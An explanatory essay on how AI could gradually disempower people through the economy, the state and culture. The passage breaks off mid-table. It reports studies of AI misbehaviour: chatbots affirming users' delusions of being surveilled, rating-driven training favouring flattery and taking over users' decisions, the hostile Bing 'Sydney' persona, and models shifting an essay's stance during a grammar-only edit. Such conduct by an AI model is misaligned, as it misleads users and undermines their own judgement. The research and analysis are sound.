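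In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep increasing its own population if every person died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

Software companies have automated the most. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But these companies still employ people to decide what to build, and they rely on chips, buildings and electricity that human workers help provide.

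Factories are much further from running without people. In 1985 the chairman of General Motors wanted a "lights-out" car factory with no human workers, but its robots could not tell car models apart or paint properly, and the company eventually shut the factory down. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports that most factories are still far from that goal. The world had about 4.7 million working industrial robots in 2024, or about one for every 56 manufacturing workers.

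AI companies buy a great deal from each other. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Money that passes from a supplier to its customer and back can make demand look stronger than it is. But this is not a production web, because human workers help to make the chips, OpenAI sells to people and to companies that serve people, and both companies have human shareholders. It would be more worrying if companies put a growing share of their output into making more machines while needing less and less human labour to do it.

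If robots could do the remaining work, the change might be fast. Binder calculates from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In an input-output table with one-year periods, that would mean a λ of about 0.5. People might well build such an economy on purpose. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. It predicts huge incentives to start this process, because it could relieve hunger and disease and give states new weapons.

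Whether an economy could run without people therefore depends largely on the last tasks that only people can do. Cotra and Lee discuss the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down. An economy that had automated 99% of its work would still stop without people if the remaining 1% included repairs to the machines that make chips.

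## Why states serve their citizens, and what AI changes

If machines did nearly all the work, people would depend heavily on governments, which protect property and can tax the owners of machines to support everyone else. But for most of recorded history, rulers taxed farmers to pay for palaces and wars and gave the farmers little in return. Many states began to provide schools, pensions and votes for most of their people only in the last two centuries.

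States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them and partly because they compete with other states. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and citizens who mostly obey the law, which gives people implicit influence. It also risks conquest or decline if it is badly organised. For much of the last two centuries both pressures favoured citizens, since a state needed healthy, educated and willing people to keep up with its rivals. AI could weaken people's influence and make competition between states work against them.

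### Taxes, soldiers and bargains

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how European states came to depend on their people. Wars became more expensive as armies grew and adopted firearms. Kings who could no longer pay for them with income from their own lands had to take money and recruits from the population. People hid their grain, refused to pay or rebelled, and crushing every revolt could cost more than bargaining. Rulers therefore made concessions, such as parliaments with a say over taxes and, much later, pensions and votes. States that could not raise enough money and men lost territory to those that could. Rulers wanted to win wars, and hardly any of them intended to create states that served their subjects.

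Kulveit and colleagues build on this account, arguing that the need for educated workers gave even autocracies a reason to invest in schools, and that in South Korea and Taiwan this investment helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its secret police, so it cannot treat their families too badly.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar told troops not to fire on protesters, then joined the protests. The president fled within days. The unit's colonel then took power, so a mutiny can remove a ruler without giving citizens control.

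### When serving people pays

A small model shows how a threat of revolt can protect people from selfish rulers. Suppose rulers can prevent a revolt by giving up a share c of the country's income. If they refuse, a revolt happens with probability p and costs them a share L. They concede if their expected loss from refusing, pL, is greater than c.

Suppose a concession would take c = 0.2 from the rulers, and refusing it carries a probability p that they lose L = 0.8. If p = 0.4, they lose 0.32 on average by refusing, so they concede. If better surveillance cuts p to 0.1, they lose only 0.08 on average by refusing, so they stop conceding. This happens once p falls below 0.25, even if the rulers are no crueller than before.

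Greater wealth could make the concession worthwhile for rulers again. If AI made the economy ten times as large, they could provide the same standard of living for 2% of income instead of 20%. If that still kept people content, rulers facing an expected loss of 8% would pay the 2%. People would live as well as before on a tenth of their former share of income, which is relative disempowerment. But if p fell to 0.01, the expected loss would be only 0.8%, and selfish rulers would give nothing.

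Rulers can also withdraw a concession once the danger has passed. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that some elites gave people the vote because people who could threaten revolt only occasionally had little reason to trust a promise of future payments. Voting rights are harder to take back, but if the threat of revolt disappeared for good, elites would have plenty of time to do so.

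A government may pay for schools even when it has no fear of revolt, so explaining school spending requires a different model. Suppose a state cares only about revenue and taxes earnings at 30%. If each dollar spent on schools raises people's lifetime earnings by $5, the state gets back $1.50 and builds the schools. With a gain of only $2, it would get back 60 cents, so it wouldn't build them. The state invests only when the tax rate multiplied by the gain per dollar spent is greater than 1, which at a 30% tax rate means a gain of more than about $3.33.

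Schooling that costs $1 and raises people's earnings by $2 would still be a good investment for them. When the gain is between $1 and $3.33, the state's financial interest conflicts with the citizens' interest. AI could push many kinds of education into that range by making skills less valuable in the labour market.

Both models leave out the laws, elections, habit and conscience that also influence real governments. States that get their money from oil and minerals offer some evidence of how much these influences matter.

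### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from rents, such as payments for oil, and relatively little from taxing its people's work. Many social scientists think such income tends to make governments less democratic and economies less healthy, a pattern they call the *resource curse*. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have a similar effect on countries that now depend on their workers. Under what they call the *intelligence curse*, powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people once their own income comes from AI.

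Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because it takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies and states are likely to control it. A government could tax those companies and no longer need a productive population. Drago and Laine also consider whether demand for human teachers would preserve teaching jobs. Parents without wages cannot pay for human teachers, even if they want them, and a government that gets its revenue from data centres has little financial reason to.

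They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse for two reasons. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them. AI also keeps improving, whereas oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia has tried to develop other industries.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rentier states can treat their people. Both were desperately poor around 1970, each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and both received just over $8,000 per person in resource income from 1995 to 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

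The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute generosity like Oman's to threats of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, so p in the model above was high. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from the intelligence curse, because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could keep p low permanently.

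They also suggest judging whether the curse is taking hold by the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in those two countries, governments elsewhere would depend much less on their citizens' earnings.

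### How strong the resource curse is

The strongest challenge to the resource curse came from the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in 2011. Earlier researchers had mostly compared oil-rich countries with others, but many oil-rich countries were poor and autocratic before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic.

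Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears in the same data from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began collecting the profit themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a lot whether AI profits go to governments or stay with companies. A government that collects little of the money cannot live on it, but the companies' owners might then become more powerful than the government.

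Institutions also matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively strong democracies did not. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

Norway is good evidence that institutions can direct a windfall to the public, but weaker evidence that those institutions would survive full automation. About 70% of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than petroleum, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries. No rentier state has ever been able to do without people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

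AI may also differ from oil in who profits from it. An oilfield is valuable partly because nobody can copy it. If many companies sell similar AI models cheaply, most of the benefit could go to their users, and the state would have no large AI profits to live on. The large rents might then come from chips, energy or land.

*Institutional Specialization* models a world in which some countries specialise in goods that need reliable law and others in natural resources. Rulers of the resource-producing countries resist reform because it would limit what they can take. In the model, improving one country's institutions strengthens the incentive for extractive institutions elsewhere. If the same held for AI, a few well-governed countries could prosper without giving others a reason to follow their example.

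Elites may also have more to fear from democracy after automation. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that people who have lost their earnings would demand much more radical redistribution, while elites would have less reason to accept it because they would need those people's labour less. In the revolt model, c rises as p falls. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship is more likely than not to become the usual form of government again, since democracy has been common for only a small part of history. The argument assumes that industrialisation was a main cause of democracy's spread, but historians still disagree about how much it contributed.

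### When rivalry makes a technology compulsory

Even a country that wants to keep people in its army and economy might be unable to if its rivals gain too much by replacing theirs with AI. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) describes how competition between states selects among institutions in this way. "Anarchy" here means that no world government protects one state from another.

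Suppose a new technology can support either a gentle or a harsh form of society, with these scores out of ten:

| | Quality of life | Competitive strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing society** | 6 | 5 |
| **Gentle use of the technology** | 8 | 6 |
| **Harsh use of the technology** | 3 | 9 |

If societies must stay within 2 points of the strongest to survive, one country's harsh use of the technology eliminates both alternatives. Quality of life then falls from 6 to 3, although the technology made 8 possible. If societies could survive 3 points behind, people could choose the gentle form and be better off than before. The result depends on how far a country can fall behind before others conquer it or force it to change.

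Drago and Laine retell an example from MacInnes and colleagues about bronze and iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made from it, and they dominated the battlefield and held power. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the elite, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. The same pressure that had made hierarchy hard to avoid now favoured ordinary people.

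Farming may be the most important case of a technology that spread even though it made life worse. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after people began farming. But farmers could feed many more people on the same land, so foragers struggled to hold territory against them.

Distance can postpone the choice, as it did for Japan before the American warships came. By Dafoe's account, Japan's rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill disappeared. The sea protected Japan well enough that it could do without guns. Nuclear weapons or strong allies might let a modern state postpone the choice too, and Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

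### Statistical evidence on rivalry

A few striking cases cannot show how often rivalry drives change. Peter Turchin and colleagues looked for the causes of advances in military technology across thousands of years. UConn Today reports that world population, growing connections and competition between large states, and a few basic inventions that led to many others mattered more than the size of a state's own population or the sophistication of its government, which were not major drivers. For example, herders north of the Black Sea invented the bit and bridle around 1000 BC and then combined them with powerful bows and iron arrowheads, making mounted archers the most feared weapon of the age.

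In 2022, Turchin and colleagues published a broader test of 17 possible causes of large, complex states, using data on 373 societies. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry. This supports the idea that war shaped how societies organised themselves, though early records are patchy and the researchers had to estimate many values.

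In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) tracked how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They measured rivalry with an index of how concentrated the world's population, industry and military power were in a few states. Lower concentration tends to mean more disputes, wars and military spending.

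When the concentration index fell from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, the use of new technologies grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.3%. At the faster rate, use doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but changes in adoption did not help to predict later changes in concentration. The link between the two became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

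The analysis has over 80,000 observations, but they all come from one world history with only a few long periods of high or low concentration. Something else that changed in those periods could explain part of the link. Sweden's first railways make rivalry a more plausible cause, because Swedish politicians supported building them out of concern about growing international competition.

None of this shows that the technologies made people worse off. In Milner and Solstad's data, countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic, so freedom and competitiveness went together. The argument about AI holds only if the two stop going together.

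### Doubts about war and cases where rivalry widened rights

Some researchers question whether war did as much to build states as Tilly thought. In *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, Butcher and Griffiths (2020) model how imperial centres bargain with smaller units over how much independence those units keep. In their account, rulers want as much revenue as they can get, with or without foreign rivals, and central control grew mainly because better transport and communications made distant places cheaper to govern directly. If so, peace would not remove the pressure for AI-run government, because AI could lower the cost of direct rule again.

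Europe may also be a poor guide to other regions. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, attributes the success of Europe's territorial states partly to their common weights and measures, which helped their economies and their capacity for war. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* describes how states elsewhere formed much faster and under strong outside pressure. Rulers who could borrow money and weapons abroad had less need to bargain with their own people.

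A state's existing institutions can influence whether military rivalry helps its citizens. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation (2016)* finds that after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by cutting taxes at first and moving spending towards social programmes, while autocracies with strong allies raised taxes and kept as much of the money as they could.

In several cases, states clearly extended political rights because they needed their citizens for war. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, during a war that needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. These examples fit Tilly's account, and an army of machines would remove much of the reason for such bargains.

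Rivalry between states can also widen rights for reasons other than the need for soldiers. During the Cold War, American officials worried that racial segregation was damaging their country's reputation in its contest with the Soviet Union, and the government made this point to the Supreme Court when it argued against segregated schools. After automation, a state that wants allies, skilled immigrants or foreign investors may still have a reason to treat people well. That reason is weaker if potential allies care mainly about access to the state's AI.

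### Armies and police without people

Kulveit and colleagues see several reasons for states to automate their own work. Rivals may gain an advantage if a state holds back, machines can process far more information than officials can, and AI systems do not take bribes or build power bases of their own. The last reason appeals to honest reformers as well as dictators.

Military command shows how many people a government now has to rely on. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a guest explains that armies have squads, companies and battalions mainly because no human commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. If each officer can direct ten subordinates, commanding 10,000 soldiers takes 1,111 officers, any of whom might delay or refuse an order. An AI system able to direct every soldier at once could replace every officer except the one at the top. If drones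 replaced the soldiers too, that officer would no longer need the cooperation of 11,110 other people.

Weapons can weaken people's position without being fully autonomous. Hariri and Wingender, in *A new data set on arms technology adoption, 1816–2023*, point out that better arms make each soldier more productive and should therefore make autocracies last longer. A ruler who can hold a city with 100 well-equipped police officers instead of 1,000 has fewer people to keep loyal and can pay each of them more.

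Human discretion has not always protected people, though. Lieberman (2025, *Daedalus*) finds that the US government's military capacity has often threatened democracy. The main exceptions were Reconstruction after the Civil War and the civil rights era, when it used federal force to support democratic rights. In both periods, many local officials used their discretion to deny Black citizens those rights. Machines that reliably enforced a fair law would have served those citizens better, but they would have enforced an unfair law just as reliably, with no soldier or clerk who could choose not to.

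Armies may be harder to automate than this suggests. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus (2023)* argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works within stable institutions, while war is full of uncertainty and opponents who try to deceive. According to the paper, military AI should work best where institutions are already strong. On that view, tax offices and city police could automate well before front-line units, and soldiers would keep some bargaining power after many taxpayers had lost theirs. A state that feared invasion would still have a reason to look after the people who might have to fight.

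Citizens who fear the government hide what they think, so the records an AI surveillance system learns from leave out much of what rulers most want to know. Cameras and phone data can still show the police who is gathering in a square. Surveillance may therefore be more useful for breaking up a protest than for predicting one, though breaking it up may be enough to lower p.

### Automated offices and their suppliers

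Administration is easier to automate than combat, and the gains could be large. An AI system could process a benefits claim in minutes and apply the same rule to everyone. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AGI could affect individual decisions, the structure of government organisations and democracy as a whole. It warns that governments could gain too much power over society, or that AGI could spread so quickly to other groups that the state loses its ability to govern. It recommends hybrid institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight.

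Oversight will be meaningful only if people have the time and authority to reject decisions. An official who has to review 1,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and will approve almost everything. The official is still legally responsible for the decisions, but the state has little reason to care what the official thinks.

Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* treats the use of AI in government administration as part of the contest between the United States and China. It finds that the United States has no clear vision for AI-enabled administration, partly because of its federal system and partly because Americans disagree about what government should be able to do. Those divisions may make government somewhat less efficient, but they also make it harder for one authority to automate everything at once.

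As states rely less on officials and soldiers, they rely more on the companies that supply their AI. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how far a supplier can restrain a state. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to give Anthropic assurances against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and went ahead under OpenAI's terms instead. OpenAI has said publicly that it also opposes both uses.

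A company can say no to a government, much as an officer can refuse an order, but the government can replace either more easily when others are willing to take the job. A law or a policy shared by all the suppliers would be harder to get around. The public also cannot check whether the limits in OpenAI's agreement work, because the deployment is classified. When human soldiers carry out an unlawful programme, some of them may report it to a journalist or a court, but an automated programme involves far fewer people who could report it.

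## How AI changes which ideas and customs spread

The Shakers, a Christian sect that reached America in 1774, required celibacy. They grew to several thousand members by the mid-nineteenth century by recruiting converts and adopting orphans, but only a handful remain today. An idea that stops its followers from having children can spread for a while, but it must keep recruiting outsiders to survive.

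Researchers in *cultural evolution* study why some ideas and customs last and others disappear. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed one of the best-known accounts in the 1980s. They argued that selection acts on ideas as it does on companies, because ideas vary, people copy them, and some spread faster than others. Some ideas spread because they benefit the people who hold them, as a good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes does. Others exploit people, as a chain letter does by threatening bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. Kulveit and colleagues compare the two kinds to mutualists and parasites in biology.

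*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects that Darwinian accounts of culture treat people as passive copiers, even though people think ideas through and change them on purpose. This is a good reason to avoid comparing ideas too closely to genes. But the argument about AI requires only that some ideas spread more than others, for whatever reason.

Until recently, an idea could last only if people remembered and repeated it, which limited the harm it could do. It had to benefit or appeal to individuals, and if it badly damaged a community, it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. An idea that killed everyone who held it would have died out with them. But a society can survive a great deal of suffering, so harmful customs could still last, as foot-binding did for centuries in China, where it crippled girls.

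### When machines create, choose and pass on ideas

Printing presses and television carried ideas much further than speech could, but people still wrote the books and made the programmes. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI now takes part in variation, transmission and selection, the three processes by which culture evolves. AI creates new variants, as when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that it calculated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. It transmits ideas when a chatbot explains a subject to a student, and it selects among them when a social network's software determines which posts people see.

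A simple model shows why the amount of machine transmission matters. Suppose a fraction m of all copying runs through machines, and most ideas spread at a rate of 1 everywhere. One unpleasant idea spreads at only 0.8 among people, but at 1.3 through machines, perhaps because they reproduce it easily. Its average rate is

0.8(1 − m) + 1.3m = 0.8 + 0.5m

This is greater than 1 when m is above 0.4. As in the replicator equation, the idea then gains share. If it starts with 1% of the population of ideas, its share changes as follows:

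| Fraction of copying through machines (m) | Average rate | Share after 20 rounds of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 28% |

An idea that people like even less must rely more on machines to spread. If it spread at 0.4 among people, m would have to exceed 0.67. If people never passed it on, m would have to exceed 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Above that value, human reluctance can no longer stop the idea from spreading, so it no longer limits harm as it once did.

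Nobody has measured m or these rates for any real idea. The model also assumes that ideas move freely between people and machines. If AI systems mostly exchanged ideas with each other, as agents that develop their own conventions might, the idea could take over among them even at a low m. But people can ignore what a machine tells them, which would lower the 1.3.

### Words that people picked up from chatbots

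Researchers can test whether people pick up habits from AI by tracking vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", much more than people did. A writer might have pasted such a word from a chatbot, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. They predicted how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that ChatGPT did not favour, but that had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

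Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

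Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the predicted level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 30% in business ones. By then many people had come to regard it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. People seem able to reject a habit picked up from AI once they notice it, but this does little to protect them from habits they don't notice.

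Saying "mug" instead of "cup" does no harm, and the experiment followed people for only a few minutes. A change in what people write or believe would matter much more.

### Whether AI makes writing more alike

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some short-story writers received ideas from an AI model and others did not. The ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). This is an externality, because each writer gets a better story while readers get less variety. The same loss may occur in science. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that scientists who use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) publish more and are cited more, while science as a whole covers fewer topics.

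It is harder to show that whole websites are becoming more uniform. Researchers usually convert each text into a long list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that some versions of this method mostly measure text length. An earlier study by Liu had suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, they still got 81% of that difference between the two groups. An apparent convergence among 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange also disappeared once they allowed for length.

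Doshi and Hauser's result also held up when Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories with three different programs. Stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were still more alike than stories by writers who had seen none. The difference was 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 in the original analysis. There is therefore good evidence that AI suggestions can narrow the range of what a group writes, but much weaker evidence that they have already narrowed public discussion.

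### Effects on opinions and judgement

AI help can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

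A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them using an expert's comments. The students had revised their own essays slightly and in different directions, but the models made large changes that moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. In its grammar edit, a model reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

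Some people also ask chatbots to make personal judgements for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, would let the AI make moral judgements, or would let it make decisions that depend on personal values.

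Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who thought intelligence agencies were following them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases of any of the three risks, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% for those about software development.

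These figures measure the potential for harm. Clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, though a single conversation often doesn't show what the user did next. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could partly reflect a change in who gives ratings.

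Users rated risky conversations more positively than average, except when they seemed to regret acting on the AI's advice. Training chatbots to win high ratings may therefore select for taking over people's decisions as well as for flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers in training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour. The usual training therefore does not prevent this selection, though it does not make it inevitable.

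### The persistence of Sydney

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and companies included these texts in the data they used to train later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, easily behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent this.

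Kulveit and colleagues regard Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that survives because machines can easily represent and reproduce it. The example is modest, since people made Sydney famous and a user generally has to prompt a model to get the character back, as they would for an imitation of Sherlock Holmes. But a pattern in the training data can outlast people's interest in it, and a more harmful one might be harder for companies to recognise and suppress.

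### When accurate advice erodes shared knowledge

AI could also weaken culture by giving people good answers. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how stock markets work, from knowledge about one's own case, such as how much risk one can bear. The MIT Stone Center explains that people usually learn both at once and add to shared general knowledge as they do. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may describe the solution on a public forum, mostly for other people's benefit. If AI supplies the fix, the programmer has less reason to study the problem, and the public loses the explanation.

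A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, which starts at 100, and let q be AI's accuracy, from 0 to 1. A person gains K(1 − q) from studying and gives up 30 to do it. Each year a tenth of the stock goes out of date, and people add 10 units if they study.

- With no AI, studying is worth 100, so people study and the stock stays at 100.
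- At q = 0.5, studying is worth 50. People still study, and they have useful advice as well.
- At q = 0.8, studying is worth only 20, so people stop. After seven years the stock has fallen to 48.

Reducing the accuracy to 0.5 at that point would not help, because studying would be worth only 24. If people gave up AI entirely, studying would be worth 48 and they would start studying again. After three years the stock would be back to 62, enough for people to keep studying even with AI accuracy at 0.5. The MIT Stone Center describes a policy that follows this logic, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents and then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

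Such a cap would be hard to defend to a patient who received worse medical advice because of it. By contrast, better sharing of what people learn, for example through public forums and open archives, always makes people better off in the model. Collapse is also less likely if AI itself adds to general knowledge, or if people keep learning anyway, as in professions with compulsory training. The MIT Stone Center cites falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence of a decline, but people may be asking fewer questions because they already have the answers.

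Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical groups with no overlapping generations. In real life, older people pass on what they learned before AI existed. That should slow the loss, but it can't prevent it forever unless some younger people also make the effort to learn.

### Cultural drift and memetic capture

The economist Robin Hanson thinks culture was going wrong long before chatbots. In his account, the world once had thousands of small, poor cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated many of those with harmful customs. Most people now belong to a few very large cultures that are rich and peaceful enough to survive bad choices, and whose norms change faster than ever. With so little variety and such weak selection, norms can shift in harmful directions, which Hanson calls *cultural drift*. His main example is the fall in birth rates,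 which are now too low in most rich countries to maintain the population without immigration.

Drift in this sense threatens a culture's survival, not necessarily its members' welfare. A couple who want one child and have one are not worse off, and few people would want famine to return to improve customs. But if Hanson is right, one limit on harmful ideas had weakened before AI arrived. A handful of chatbots advising billions of people could reduce variety further.

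*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the stronger claim that disempowerment begins in culture. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting. But culture shapes what people want, so if machines gradually changed it, people might feel no loss and see nothing to resist. Sahoo describes machines replacing people in making culture, in choosing what others see and, most seriously, in helping one another work out their values. These changes in values would then affect politics and markets.

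*Memetic Capture* makes an argument but presents no new data, and its central claim is hard to test because contented people could be either well served or captured. The order of events it proposes is also doubtful. Companies built chatbots to make money, and many people first used them for work, so the process could just as well begin in the economy. Sahoo argues more convincingly that cultural change can make losses elsewhere harder to recognise.

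### How people resist, adapt and learn

People have absorbed powerful new media before. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites the view of Farrell and colleagues that large AI models are cultural technologies comparable to writing, print and markets. Societies adapted to print partly by developing copyright, libel laws and professional editors. Some communities deliberately shape how they use technology. Many Amish groups in North America, for example, keep telephones out of the home but allow a shared one nearby, so that calls don't replace visits.

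Individuals also choose how much to use AI. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 55 people who could use the chatbot refused to let it write any of their essay. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies develop "antibodies" to new media, but point out that these took decades to develop, through painful experience with spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. AI may produce new forms of manipulation faster than people can learn to recognise them.

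Machine ideas can also improve human judgement, as they did in Go. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players copied the program, but they also began to play moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's own.

Useful ideas from AI systems do not always spread. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which people copied an AI system's better solution, but later learners did not adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann et al., 2025) found that such discoveries can last if people can learn them, teach them and see that they work. Go meets these conditions unusually well because every game has a clear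 result. It is much harder to tell whether an AI system's advice about politics or marriage was good.

AI can also increase variety. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people have used language models to revive nearly extinct languages. The effect may depend on how many different systems people use. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a model in which AI systems that each combine information from one community or topic improve what people learn. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that the same may be true of writing, where one general assistant could pull everyone towards similar ideas, while several specialised ones might expose writers to a wider range.

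## How changes in the economy, state and culture affect each other

Cigarette companies spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and make smoking look attractive. The resulting changes in the state and the culture protected the companies' sales. Kulveit and colleagues give this as an example of how harm in one societal system, here the economy, can spread to the others.

The economy, state and culture can correct each other. Governments regulate companies, voters restrain governments, and a scandal can ruin a firm that has broken no law. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy state and culture would repair the damage if AI weakened people's position in the economy. Influence between systems can harm people as easily as it helps them, using one system to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it, and the same incentives to rely on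 AI act on all three systems.

### Influence that can help or harm

Each system affects the other two, which makes six links. Each link can work for people or against them:

| Link | When it helps people | When it harms people |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy to state** | Business taxes pay for hospitals | Companies lobby against safety rules |
| **Economy to culture** | Firms sponsor museums | Advertising makes smoking glamorous |
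| **State to economy** | Laws ban child labour | Officials seize people's property |
| **State to culture** | Public schools teach reading | Censors hide abuses |
| **Culture to state** | Voters demand reform | Prejudice leads to discriminatory laws |
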